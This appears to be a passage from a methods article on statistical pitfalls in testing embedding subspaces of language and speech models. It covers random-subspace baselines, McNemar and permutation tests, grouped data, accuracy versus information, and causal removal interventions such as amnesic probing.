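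All these results come from answers that the researchers supplied. On common-sense questions, the centroid rule reached 0.957 for supplied answers but only 0.688 for answers that Qwen2-7B chose itself. Most of the scores therefore describe how embeddings separate when a model reads right and wrong answers, and they poorly predict how well the method would detect the model's own mistakes.

### Variance explained is a poor guide to relevance

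Partial least squares (PLS) uses the labels to put useful directions first. Principal component analysis (PCA) ignores the labels and ranks directions by variance, so a useful direction can come very late. In the example with within-class variances of 4 and 0.25, the first coordinate accounts for 80% of the total variance and gives 69% accuracy on its own, while the second accounts for 20% and gives 98%.

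Orzechowska and Baayen (2026), in *Polish phonology and morphology through the lens of distributional semantics*, show this with real embeddings. They took 7,997 Polish word forms that begin with consonant clusters and used LDA with leave-one-out cross-validation to predict properties of each word from its static, 300-dimensional fastText vector. They then repeated the analysis with only the leading principal components.

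| Property | Accuracy, all 300 dimensions | Always guessing the largest class | Components needed to come close |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 99% | 49% | about 10 |
| Case | 89% | 28% | about 50 |
| Aspect (completed or ongoing action) | 97% | 60% | about 100 |
| Number of consonants in the cluster | 81% | 57% | at least 200 |
| Markedness (how unusual the order of sounds is) | 82% | 30% | at least 250 |

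The first 50 components account for 55% of the variance, and the first 100 account for 73%. A researcher who kept only the first 100 because they account for most of the variance would keep almost all the information about tense and aspect but lose some of the information about clusters.

Accuracy on the cluster properties keeps improving up to 200 or more dimensions, while the accuracy of the correctness probes declines after eight. This is partly because of the amount of data: nearly 8,000 words are plenty for estimating 300 dimensions, but TruthfulQA has only 817 questions for embeddings with at least 768 coordinates.

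It is unclear what the late components contribute. The 7,997 forms come from only 418 dictionary words, an average of 19 forms per word. Leave-one-out keeps the other forms of a word in the training set, and these usually begin with the same cluster. LDA could therefore predict the cluster by identifying the word, and telling 418 words apart may well take 200 dimensions. Identifying a verb would not reveal its tense, since the same verb appears in several tenses. Holding out all forms of a word together would show how much this matters. fastText also builds its vectors from sequences of letters, so they contain some information about spelling. But Orzechowska and Baayen found a similar ordering of properties with Word2vec, which treats each word as a unit, although its accuracies were lower.

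The leading components also depend on which embeddings go into the PCA. *What Does Each Part of Speech Need?* (Xue, Wei et al., 2026) compared one PCA for a whole table of static embeddings with a separate PCA for each part of speech. With the same number of dimensions, the separate PCAs better preserved similarities between verbs and between adjectives. The paper's corpus has more than twice as many noun tokens as verb tokens, so a shared PCA probably favours directions along which nouns vary. Describing a subspace as "the first 50 principal components" is therefore incomplete without specifying the data used to find them.

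### Random subspaces of the same dimension

Classifiers can do surprisingly well on a random subspace. Naowarat and colleagues classified 39 speech sounds with 57.9% accuracy using random subspaces of HuBERT's embeddings, compared with 7.8% for always guessing the most common sound. In a BERT model fine-tuned to classify professions, random subspaces gave 84.1% accuracy, the same as the full embedding. Accuracy above chance is therefore not enough to justify choosing a particular subspace.

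On average, a random $r$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space keeps $r/d$ of the squared distance between two centroids. If the classes spread equally in every direction, the distance in standard deviations shrinks only by a factor of $\sqrt{r/d}$. Two centroids that are 8 standard deviations apart in 4,096 dimensions are typically 1 standard deviation apart in 64 random dimensions, which gives 69% accuracy. In 256 dimensions they are typically 2 apart, which gives 84%, and in 1,024 they are 4 apart, which gives 98%.

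To draw the baseline:

1. Fill a $d\times r$ matrix with independent draws from a standard normal distribution.
2. Apply a QR decomposition, a standard routine that replaces the columns with directions of length 1 at right angles while keeping their span.
3. Project the embeddings and rerun the whole cross-validated analysis, with the same folds and centring as for the chosen subspace.
4. Repeat with new matrices and keep every score.

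$r$ has to be the number of dimensions that the chosen subspace uses. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) studied the subspaces spanned by the weights of probes that choose between $k$ answers. Adding the same vector to the weights of every answer doesn't change the probe's choices, so at most $k-1$ dimensions matter. They centred the weights before finding the span, and gave the random subspaces the same number of dimensions as the centred span.

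The number of random subspaces to draw depends on the purpose. Naowarat and colleagues averaged over five draws, while Park and colleagues used 100 for one measure and 32 for another. If accuracy varies between draws with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the standard error of the average is 1.3 points with five draws and 0.3 with 100. Finding where the chosen subspace ranks among the random ones takes more draws than estimating an average, for the same reason that estimating a small p-value takes many shuffles. A centroid classifier is fast enough to run on several hundred draws.

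This baseline controls for the number of dimensions but not for variance. In the Polish vectors, 50 random directions would hold about 17% of the variance on average, compared with 55% for the first 50 principal components. If the principal components score higher, it may be because they hold more of the variance overall. A closer match comes from shuffling the training labels, finding the span of the resulting centroids, and classifying the true labels inside it. These subspaces have the right number of dimensions. They also favour high-variance directions without using the true labels, because differences between the averages of random groups tend to lie along the directions in which embeddings vary most.

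Random subspaces also help in judging whether two chosen subspaces are distinct. Park and colleagues trained one probe to predict the correct answer to a question and another to predict the answer the model would give. In the late layers of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the average angle between the two probes' subspaces was close to 90°. This is weak evidence that the subspaces are distinct, because random subspaces of the same size average 88.7°. In thousands of dimensions, almost any two small subspaces are nearly at right angles.

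However, the two projections of the embeddings arranged the examples in similar ways. They scored between 0.4 and 0.8 on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement, while comparisons with random subspaces scored at most about 0.2. Two subspaces can be at right angles and still carry much of the same information, because the embeddings' components along many directions are correlated.

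## What a difference in accuracy between subspaces supports

Suppose a nearest-centroid classifier labels 60 of 100 test examples correctly in one subspace and 57 in another. If the two classes are equally common and the predictions are independent, guessing would get 60 or more right with probability 0.028, and 57 or more with probability 0.097. At a threshold of 0.05, only the first result is significant, but the evidence that the subspaces differ is just a difference of three correct labels.

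The same mistake can occur with p-values that look far apart. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2, which correspond to effects 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. If they come from two separate experiments of the same kind, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt2$ times larger, so the results are only about 1.1 standard errors apart, and the p-value for the difference is 0.28. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* describes an analysis of 520 neuroscience articles, where the mistake appeared in about half of those with a suitable design. In the paper's own sample of studies on whether a treatment affects the sexes differently, only 29% of the analyses tested that difference directly.

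### Three hypotheses and their tests

Three null hypotheses are easy to confuse here, and each needs its own kind of randomisation.

| Null hypothesis | What to randomise | What a low p-value leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The embeddings in this subspace are unrelated to the labels | The labels | Whether another subspace does better |
| The classifier is equally accurate in two subspaces | Which subspace gets which result, example by example | Why they differ, and whether new training examples would give the same result |
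| The chosen subspace is no better than a random one of equal dimension | The directions | Whether the advantage would hold for new examples, and whether it comes only from higher variance |

*Beyond Accuracy*, the study of directions tied to the language of a text, includes a good example of the comparison with random directions. It tests subspaces of eight sizes, from 1 to 100 dimensions, and at each size also tests random directions and the leading principal components, which hold more of the variance. It also shuffles the labels five times and treats the result as a rough indication of chance, since five shuffles cannot give a p-value below 1/6.

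### Comparing two subspaces on the same examples

When a classifier labels the same examples in two subspaces, the examples it gets right in both or wrong in both do not help to tell the subspaces apart. Only the discordant examples do, meaning those it gets right in just one of the two. Let $b$ be the number it gets right only in subspace A and $c$ the number it gets right only in subspace B. The difference in correct answers is $b-c$. If the two accuracies are truly equal, each discordant example is equally likely to favour A or B, like a coin flip. McNemar's test compares $b$ and $c$ on that basis, either with exact binomial probabilities or by treating

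$$\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

as a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom.

If one subspace gives 60 correct answers out of 100 and the other gives 57, $b-c$ is 3, and the difference is not significant however much the two sets of correct answers overlap. If the 57 are all among the 60, then $b=3$ and $c=0$, and the exact two-sided p-value is 0.25. If the two sets overlap as little as possible, then $b=43$ and $c=40$, and the p-value is 0.83.

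Versions of the McNemar test can disagree near the 0.05 threshold. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026), two language models differ in accuracy by 0.46 percentage points on 10,042 questions, and the p-value is 0.049 with the chi-squared version and 0.054 with the exact one. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* finds that the exact test is too cautious, with a false positive rate barely above 3% even with 100 pairs. The mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result, has a false positive rate much closer to 5%.

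The same comparison also works as a permutation test. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses it to compare classifiers on 900 Reddit comments, and the steps carry over directly to subspaces:

1. Collect one held-out prediction per example from each subspace, with the same folds for both.
2. Flip a coin for each example, and on heads swap its two predictions.
3. Recompute the difference in accuracy.
4. Repeat thousands of times and count how often the difference, in either direction, is at least as large as the real one.

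Kotawala also gives a formula for the number of examples needed to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ at the 5% level:

$$N^*=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma_D^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma_D^2$ is the variance of the difference between the two scores on an example. For a true gap of three percentage points, with 20% of examples discordant, this comes to about 1,740 examples. Testing the two subspaces on separate sets of examples would take about 4,230 in each. Subspace studies with a few hundred examples are therefore unlikely to detect gaps of this size.

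### When examples come in groups

McNemar's test assumes that the examples are independent. Suppose there are six sentences with ten recordings each. Subspace A gets six recordings of one sentence right that B gets wrong, and the two give identical results on all the other recordings. McNemar's test gives $p=0.03$, but the six differences may have a common cause because they all come from the same sentence. If the researcher instead swaps A's and B's results for all recordings of a sentence together, the difference is always six in one direction or the other, so $p=1$.

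Accounting for groups of related questions can change conclusions in large datasets too. Kotawala examined nine pairs of neighbouring models on a leaderboard based on 12,032 questions from 14 subjects. For four of the pairs, the benchmark was too small to reliably detect a gap of the observed size. The number rose to six when the analysis allowed for similarity among questions on the same subject.

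*Reliability of Family Proxy Data for Studies of Malignant Mesothelioma*, which compares patients' answers with those of their relatives, uses a version of McNemar's test for grouped data by Durkalski and colleagues:

$$\chi^2=\frac{\left(\sum_k (b_k-c_k)/n_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\left((b_k-c_k)/n_k\right)^2}.$$

Here $b_k$ and $c_k$ are the discordant counts in group $k$, which has $n_k$ examples. For the six sentences, the formula gives $\chi^2=1$ and a p-value of 0.32. It depends only on the difference in accuracy within each group, so readers can run the test if a paper reports both accuracies for every group.

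Listing every possible swap is better when there are few groups. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, automatically lists all $2^n$ swap patterns for $n$ items when $n$ is at most 12.

Swapping whole groups also requires a stronger assumption than equal accuracy. *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests* (DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2020) compares a model's performance on two groups of people. The strong null hypothesis is that the two distributions are identical, and the weak one is that only the performance measure is equal. The paper shows that ordinary permutation tests can reject the weak hypothesis far too often even when it is true.

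With single, independent examples, equal accuracy is enough to make the swap test valid, because the difference can only be 1, 0 or −1, and 1 and −1 are then equally likely. With whole sentences, the differences can be asymmetric even when accuracy is equal. In an extreme case, subspace A classifies one more recording correctly than B in seven-eighths of all sentences and seven fewer in the rest. The two are equally accurate on average, but a sample of six sentences has a 45% chance of including only sentences where A is ahead. The swap test would then give $p=2/64=0.03$, so its false positive rate would be 45%. DiCiccio and colleagues divide the difference by an estimate of its standard error before permuting. That makes the test valid in large samples, but it would not help here, with only six sentences.

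### Variation from the training sample

If each centroid averages only five examples, a different five could reverse which of two subspaces has the higher accuracy. Dietterich (1998) points out in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms* that McNemar's test ignores this variation, because it compares two classifiers that have already been trained. With a large enough test set, the test will detect a small difference that exists only because of which examples formed the centroids.

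The training sets in cross-validation often overlap heavily. With eight sentences and one held out at a time, any two folds share six of their seven training sentences. Dietterich therefore proposed splitting the data in half five times, training on each half and testing on the other. The two training sets in a split share no examples, so the results reflect more of the variation that comes from training. In his experiments, this method had an acceptable false positive rate and slightly more power than McNemar's test. The extra computation is trivial for centroids, but the comparison then applies to centroids built from half the data.

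### The ParaGeo study

*ParaGeo*, the study of speaking styles, compares a full representation with a 16-dimensional projection. It uses GLM-4-Voice, a language model that takes in and produces speech. The model generated recordings of eight sentences, such as "The museum opens at nine o'clock tomorrow", in 80 requested styles, including a whisper, a very fast pace and a sarcastic tone. It then received each recording with the same instruction to attend to how the sentence was spoken, so the prompt did not name the style. Of the 640 combinations of sentence and style, 590 gave usable recordings.

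*ParaGeo* represents each recording by averaging the key and value vectors from the model's attention modules over the recording at each of six layers, then joining the averages into one vector. It subtracts the mean for the recording's sentence and uses principal component analysis to find 16 directions that hold 62% of the remaining variance. It then removes from these directions any component along the differences between sentence means, to reduce the influence of the words themselves.

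Centroids from seven sentences then label the recordings of the eighth by cosine similarity.

| | Full representation | 16-dimensional projection | Projection, labels shuffled within sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels out of 590 | 69 (11.7%) | 56 (9.5%) | about 7 (1.25%) |
| Average cosine, same style in different sentences | 0.152 | 0.285 | 0.017 |

None of the 1,000 shuffles matched the projection on either measure, so both p-values are 1/1,001. This is strong evidence that the projected vectors carry information related to the requested style, but the shuffles do not test the difference between 69 and 56.

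The totals are not enough to tell whether that difference is statistically significant. If the 56 recordings that the classifier gets right in the projection are also right in the full representation, then 13 recordings are right only in the full representation, and McNemar's exact p-value is 0.0002. If no recording is right in both, then 69 are right only in the full representation and 56 only in the projection, and the chi-squared version of the test gives 0.25. The p-value falls below 0.05 only if at least 41 recordings are right in both. Some overlap is very likely because the projection is part of the full representation, but the totals do not show how much.

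These p-values also treat the recordings as independent, although recordings of the same sentence share the same words and the same 80 centroids. Swapping results by whole sentences avoids this assumption, but there are only $2^8=256$ ways to do it. If the full representation is ahead in all eight sentences, the p-value is 2/256, or 0.008. If its leads are 9, 6, 4, 1, −1, −2, −2 and −2, which also add up to 13, the p-value is 0.37.

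Comparing the real difference of 13 recordings with the differences that shuffled labels produce could make it look more unusual than it is. With shuffled labels, the projection usually gets between 3 and 12 recordings right, so two such scores seldom differ by as much as 13. But those scores come from classifiers with no information about style. Two equally good classifiers that each get about 60 right can differ by much more, with a standard deviation of up to 11 if their correct answers do not overlap.

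The permutation test is valid for these 16 directions, because *ParaGeo* fitted them without the style labels and kept them fixed during the shuffles. But it also used the held-out sentence to fit them, so the 9.5% does not estimate accuracy on a new sentence. Directions fitted to only seven sentences would probably capture less of the variation in the eighth, which would widen the gap. Centring also uses all the held-out sentence's recordings, so the method could not classify a single new recording on its own.

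### How similarity can rise while accuracy falls

The projection nearly doubles the average cosine between recordings of the same style, yet the classifier gets fewer of them right. *ParaGeo* gives a small mathematical example in which both happen. Four styles combine two features, $f$ and $b$, each either +1 or −1. A recording in sentence $s$, also +1 or −1, has the embedding

$$x=(f,\; sLf,\; b\epsilon).$$

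The first coordinate depends only on $f$. The second also depends on $f$, but its sign changes with the sentence. The third is small and depends on $b$. With $L=0.5$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the style with $f=b=1$ is at (1, 0.5, 0.1) in the first sentence and at (1, −0.5, 0.1) in the second. The table compares this style's recording from the second sentence with centroids from the first.

| Style $(f, b)$ | Centroid | Cosine, all coordinates | Cosine, first coordinate only |
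|---|---|---|---|
| (+1, +1), correct | (1, 0.5, 0.1) | 0.603 | 1 |
| (+1, −1) | (1, 0.5, −0.1) | 0.587 | 1 |
| (−1, +1) | (−1, −0.5, 0.1) | −0.587 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | (−1, −0.5, −0.1) | −0.603 | −1 |

With all three coordinates, the centroid of the correct style is nearest by a small margin for every recording, so accuracy is 100%. Projecting onto the first coordinate removes the part that changes with the sentence, and the cosine between recordings of the same style rises from 0.60 to 1. But the projection also removes $b$, so two styles tie for every recording and accuracy falls to 50%.

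The example proves that the two results are compatible, but it doesn't show that the same thing happened in GLM-4-Voice. *ParaGeo* does not identify which distinctions its projection removed. The projection may keep broad differences, such as between a whisper and a shout, and lose fine ones, such as between high and very high pitch. Exact-label accuracy penalizes confusing high pitch with very high pitch as much as confusing high pitch with crying.

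Dimension can also partly explain a higher average cosine. Unrelated vectors spread evenly over $r$ dimensions have cosines that vary around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt r$, and an uneven spread makes them vary more. In 16 dimensions the standard deviation is therefore at least 0.25, almost as large as the same-style average of 0.285, so an embedding will often be closer to one of the 79 wrong centroids than to the right one.

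### What a real difference would allow

Suppose a study like *ParaGeo* used forty sentences and found the full representation reliably more accurate. This would support the claim that, with that many training recordings, the cosine rule recovers more of these labels from the full representation than from these 16 dimensions. Concluding that the missing dimensions specialise in style, or that the projection contains less information about style, would require ruling out several other explanations.

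**Unequal dimension.** Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, trained linear probes on embeddings from several models to tell ten languages apart. They split each embedding into the principal components that hold 98% of the variance and the remaining components. In some layers, just two components held 98% of the variance. Probes on those two performed at chance, while probes on the rest reached 96% to 99% accuracy.

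This difference in accuracy is good evidence that a small share of the variance can carry nearly all the readable information about language. It is weaker evidence for Holmström and colleagues' further claim that language has been "relocated" to the low-variance directions in these layers. In Qwen3-8B, the high-variance subspace lost accuracy in the same layers where it shrank to 2 dimensions, leaving 4,094 in the low-variance subspace. Testing random two-dimensional subspaces would show how much of that loss is due to size alone.

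Brain imaging has the same problem. In the motion example from Ritchie and colleagues, one study's accuracy was 86% for the primary visual cortex and 65% for MT+. *Using multivariate decoding to go beyond contrastive analyses in consciousness research* describes another study, in which accuracy was as high for MT+ as for the earlier visual areas once the analysis used the same number of voxels (the small cubes that make up a brain scan) from each.

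A smaller subspace can also give higher accuracy because its centroids or probe weights are easier to estimate. For *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) wrote 324 short texts that express 18 reasoning concepts in six forms, including English, Python code and mathematical notation. They trained a linear probe to recognise the concept in one form and tested it on another, where chance accuracy was 5.6%. Projecting the embeddings onto ten dimensions raised accuracy from 32.7% to 52.8% in GPT-2 XL and from 53.9% to 71.9% in Llama-3.1-8B.

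The projection is computed from the embedding, so it cannot have added information. With only 54 training texts and thousands of coordinates, the probe on the full embedding probably had too little data to find the right weights. Yuan and Su also chose the ten directions from the concepts' averages over all the texts, including those they tested on. When they left three concepts out of that step, accuracy on the omitted concepts was 43.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, below the 53.9% for the full embedding. These figures may not be directly comparable, because the test on omitted concepts may have offered fewer concepts to choose from. Still, part of the original gain probably came from using the test labels.

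In *ParaGeo*, each centroid averages at most seven recordings, so noise probably lowers accuracy more in the full representation than in the projection. More sentences might therefore widen the accuracy gap. Repeating the comparison with three, five and seven training sentences would show whether the gap grows with the number of sentences.

When accuracy is close to its maximum, separating the classes further raises it only a little. For two classes with equal, bell-shaped spread, moving the centroids from one to two standard deviations apart raises accuracy from 69% to 84%, but moving them from four to five apart raises it only from 97.7% to 99.4%. Two subspaces that both score 99% may therefore differ considerably in how well they separate the classes. A harder test or fewer training examples could reveal the difference.

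The ceiling can also be far below 100%. Dietterich notes that if a fixed share of the test labels is wrong, no classifier can have a lower error rate than that share. In *ParaGeo*, 15 of the 80 styles are instructions to pause after or stress a particular word, such as "must" or "careful". Almost none of these words appear in the eight sentences. Three of the styles are slightly different wordings of an instruction to emphasize "must". The model may well have had no consistent way to speak these styles, in which case no classifier could recover them from any subspace. This limits both scores and makes 11.7% a poor guide to how much of the recoverable style information the classifier finds.

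The loss in accuracy from removing a subspace measures what that subspace adds to the rest, which can be much less than what it contains. Suppose two coordinates each separate two classes with 84% accuracy. If their noise is identical, using both still gives 84%, so removing one doesn't change the accuracy. If their noise is independent, using both gives 92%, so removing one lowers the accuracy by eight points. In both cases, the removed coordinate by itself is 34 points above chance.

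The opposite can happen with a trained probe. If one coordinate is the label plus noise and another is the same noise alone, a linear probe can subtract the second from the first and classify every example correctly, even though the noise coordinate alone gives chance accuracy. The nearest-centroid rule cannot do this because both class averages are zero on the noise coordinate.

For the same reason, researchers who remove directions should say whether they retrained the classifier afterwards. *Beyond Accuracy* reports results with and without retraining. Testing the original probe on the altered embeddings shows how much it relied on the removed directions, while training a probe on the altered embeddings shows how much it can still recover without them.

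If one subspace predicts emotion more accurately than another, it may only be better at representing a correlated property such as loudness. A whisper is quiet, for example, and a tired voice may be slow. Emotion, pitch, pace and rhythm can all vary together among the *ParaGeo* styles, and the model's representation of a recording may also reflect its length. Testing both subspaces on loudness and length would help check for this, as would comparing them on recordings matched for those properties. Naowarat and colleagues' measures of purity and interference serve the same purpose for professions and gender.

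### Accuracy points are not amounts of information

A projection that gets 56 recordings right when the full representation gets 69 has 81% of the full score. It does not necessarily keep 81% of the information about style, because accuracy and information are on different scales. *ParaGeo* warns against reading its results as a percentage of information retained. The table shows how much information a predicted label gives about the true one for two equally common classes with errors equally likely in both.

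| Accuracy | Points above chance | Information in the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 0.03 bits |
| 70% | 20 | 0.12 bits |
| 80% | 30 | 0.28 bits |
| 90% | 40 | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 50 | 1 bit |

Raising accuracy from 50% to 60% adds 0.03 bits, while raising it from 90% to 100% adds 0.47. Ten-point gains in two subspaces can therefore represent very different amounts of information.

Two subspaces with the same accuracy can also carry different amounts of information about the class. Suppose one subspace determines the class of half the examples and carries no information about the rest. Guessing the rest gives 75% accuracy overall, and the subspace carries 0.5 bits. If another subspace indicates the correct class with a probability of 75% for every example, its accuracy is the same but it carries only 0.19 bits.

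Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, derive limits on the information estimate that a probe with a given accuracy can produce. For $C$ classes, accuracy $a$ and a probe that never gives the true label a probability below $\epsilon$, the estimate $\hat I$ satisfies

$$H(Y)-a\log C+(1-a)\log\epsilon \;<\; \hat I \;<\; H(Y)-(1-a)\log 2,$$

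where $H(Y)$ is again the uncertainty about the label. With two equally common classes, 75% accuracy and $\epsilon=0.01$, the limits are −1.4 and 0.75 bits. True mutual information is never negative, so the lower limit says nothing about it. A probe's estimate can be negative when its wrong answers are very confident.

Choi and colleagues also show why decoding can improve without any gain in information. Processing cannot add information, yet in the speech model they studied, a linear probe's estimate of the information about which word was spoken was highest in the middle layers. Processing up to those layers had made the information easier for a linear probe to read, even if some of it had been lost. Yuan and Su's results suggest that projecting onto a subspace can have the same effect.

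A measure of usable information avoids some of these problems by specifying the kind of probe in its definition. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R),$$

where $H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid R)$ is the lowest average loss that any probe in a chosen family $\mathcal V$, such as linear probes, can reach when it sees the representation $R$. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the lowest loss without it. The result is in bits, but it applies only to that family of probes.

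Hewitt and colleagues then measure what a representation adds to a baseline $B$ by training one probe on the baseline and another on the baseline and the representation together, and comparing the two. Subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's score can miss what the representation adds. For example, a representation might hold only the parts of speech that the word itself does not determine. It would then score worse than the word alone, despite adding something new.

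This method helped to answer a question that Hewitt and Liang had left open about ELMo, where the first layer seemed better than the second for parts of speech. Subtracting the word-embedding baseline gave 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. When the probes also received the word embeddings, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the first layer's apparent advantage came from information that the word embeddings already contained.

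A researcher can train one probe on the subspace and another on the full embedding. The difference in their losses estimates what the dimensions outside the subspace add. This calculation needs probabilities, which the nearest-centroid rule does not produce, so it requires a different probe, such as logistic regression.

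## Whether the model uses what the classifier decodes

Later layers of a model may not use information that a classifier can decode from a subspace. Each later module multiplies the embedding $h$ by its own weight matrix $W$. If a direction $v$ satisfies $Wv=0$, then $W(h+v)=Wh$, so moving the embedding along $v$ does not change the module's output. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call the directions that affect nothing later in the network its behavioural null-space, and a classifier can score perfectly using only those directions.

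Suppose class A's embeddings cluster around (1, 1) and class B's around (−1, −1), and the later layers use only the second coordinate. A centroid classifier restricted to the first coordinate would get nearly every example right, even though setting that coordinate to zero would not change the model's answers.

### Probing accuracy and grammar in 32 models

If models generally used what probes decode, one might expect models with more decodable syntax to be better at grammar. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to recover each sentence's dependency tree, which links every word to the word it depends on grammatically. They compared probe accuracy with performance on BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical point, such as "donate" or "donates" after a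 plural subject. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a higher probability.

Probe accuracy explained almost none of the variation in BLiMP scores. For the three kinds of syntax probe, adjusted $R^2$ was 0.049, 0.035 and −0.033, with p-values of 0.12, 0.16 and 1.00. Of 13 grammatical phenomena, only anaphor agreement (choosing between "himself" and "herself", for example) was significantly related to probe accuracy, and only for two of the probes. Agarwal and colleagues doubt even that result, because a control probe trained on similarity between word meanings also predicted scores on one of the phenomena.

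They also checked whether the probe found the link that decides each pair, such as the one between subject and verb, in individual sentences from four difficult sets of pairs. In three of the sets, for most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong on only 40–60% of pairs. This is about the rate expected if their results were unrelated. For example, if each were right 60% of the time, independently, they would match on 52% of pairs.

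The comparison across 32 models is too small to rule out a moderate relationship. Its adjusted $R^2$ of 0.049 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.1 to 0.6. Every model might also depend on its syntactic information and have enough of it. The study is good evidence against ranking models by probe accuracy, but finding out whether a particular model uses a subspace requires changing its embeddings.

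### Removing, moving and swapping

Researchers change embeddings in three main ways. In each case, they put the altered embedding back into the model, run the remaining layers, and compare the result with the original output.

| Operation | New embedding | Control | What a larger effect than the control's supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a subspace | $h-UU^\top h$ | Remove random subspaces of the same dimension | The output depends on something in the subspace |
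| Move toward another centroid | $h+(c_B-c_A)$ | Move the same distance in a random direction, or toward a third centroid | Adding the average difference between the classes is enough to change the output |
| Swap a component with another example's embedding $h'$ | $h-UU^\top h+UU^\top h'$ | Swap in a random subspace, or with an example of the same class | The component in the subspace helps determine which of the two outputs the model gives |

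In the example with centroids at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), moving an embedding from A to B changes the model's output, even though the later layers ignore the first coordinate. A successful centroid move therefore does not show that the model uses every direction in which the classes differ. Swapping one coordinate at a time would show that only the second affects the output.

### Removing too much or too little

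Elazar and colleagues introduced the removal test in 2021 under the name amnesic probing. They trained a linear classifier, removed its directions, and repeated this until new classifiers failed. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) compared this iterative method with mean projection, which removes the direction between each class's centroid and the centroid of everything else. The table shows how often BERT predicted the right word after each kind of removal. Without any removal, it did so 94.1% of the time.

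| Property removed | Iterative method | Same number of random directions | Mean projection | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation (41 classes) | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Fine part of speech (45) | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Coarse part of speech (12) | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

The iterative method used as many as 779 projections on embeddings with 768 coordinates, so it can have left very little of them intact. For two of the three properties, random projections did even more damage, so the drop in those cases is not evidence about grammar. Mean projection removed at most 45 directions. Removing that many random directions had almost no effect, so BERT's predictions depend on something in the centroid directions.

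The removed information could still be a property that only correlates with part of speech. To check, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the model after the removal. Accuracy reached about 97% for all three properties with mean projection, compared with 87% to 97% for the iterative method. This suggests that mean projection did little other damage. But 97% is higher than the original accuracy of 94.1%, so the labels probably did more than replace the missing information.

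*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) describes a trade-off between completeness (how fully an intervention changes the target property) and selectivity (how little it changes others). It combines the two in a harmonic mean, so an intervention with a completeness of 0.9 and a selectivity of 0.3 scores only 0.45. An intervention that changes nothing is perfectly selective but scores zero because its completeness is zero.

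Removing only the direction of a trained probe can leave the property in the embeddings. Many researchers overlook this and conclude from a small effect that the model does not need the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, removed the probe's direction in models trained on tasks such as tracking how deeply brackets are nested, then trained a new probe on the altered embeddings. The new probe recovered the original accuracy in every case examined.

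Jiang explains this with an embedding that holds the same label twice, as $(y, y)$. If the probe uses the first coordinate, removing its direction leaves $(0, y)$. Performance then collapses if the later layers also use the first coordinate, even though the second still holds the label. If they use the second coordinate, performance does not change, even though the model depends on the label. Neither result shows whether the model needs the label.

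Jiang then removed directions until linear probes did no better than chance. This lowered the relative accuracy of two pretrained models by 71% and 89%, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered it by less than 3%. In one of these models, removing a single direction had lowered accuracy on one task by 0.02%.

Removing the whole span of the centroids leaves no second linear copy of the property in the embedding. But the information may survive there in a form that linear probes miss, or in the embeddings of other tokens, from which attention can copy it back. Later modules may also compensate. So the model may still use the property even if removing the span has no effect.

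### Syntactic and semantic centroids

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied sentence embeddings from DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. They removed the part of each embedding that lies along the sentence's own syntactic or semantic centroid. The syntactic centroid is the average embedding of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech. For "We must carefully observe the rules", one such sentence is "We can barely see the stars". The semantic centroid is the average embedding of the sentence's translations into six languages.

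As a control, they permuted the centroids, so each sentence lost the component along an unrelated sentence's centroid. They measured the effects on two probes. One is a linear classifier that identifies which of 96 part-of-speech sequences a sentence has. The other ranks paraphrases by cosine similarity and counts how often the right one is in the top three. The table gives each probe's result at its best layer.

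| Removed | Part-of-speech sequence | Right paraphrase in top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85% | 85% |
| Own syntactic centroid | 10% | 90% |
| Permuted syntactic centroid | 81% | 85% |
| Own semantic centroid | 85% | 66% |
| Permuted semantic centroid | 85% | 83% |

Removing the permuted centroids had little effect, so the large drops are not just the result of losing one direction. But the fall from 85% to 10% is partly a result of the method. It uses the sentence's true category to choose which direction to remove, which leaves the embedding with a dot product of zero with that category's centroid, so a classifier that relies on class averages is almost bound to fail. The results for the other probe are more informative. Removing the syntactic centroid did not make paraphrases harder to find, and removing the semantic centroid did not make the grammatical sequence harder to identify.

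Even this separation depends on the measure. Acevedo and colleagues found that removing syntactic centroids made paraphrases less similar when measured by which sentences were nearest neighbours, especially in the middle layers, but slightly improved the paraphrase probe's results.

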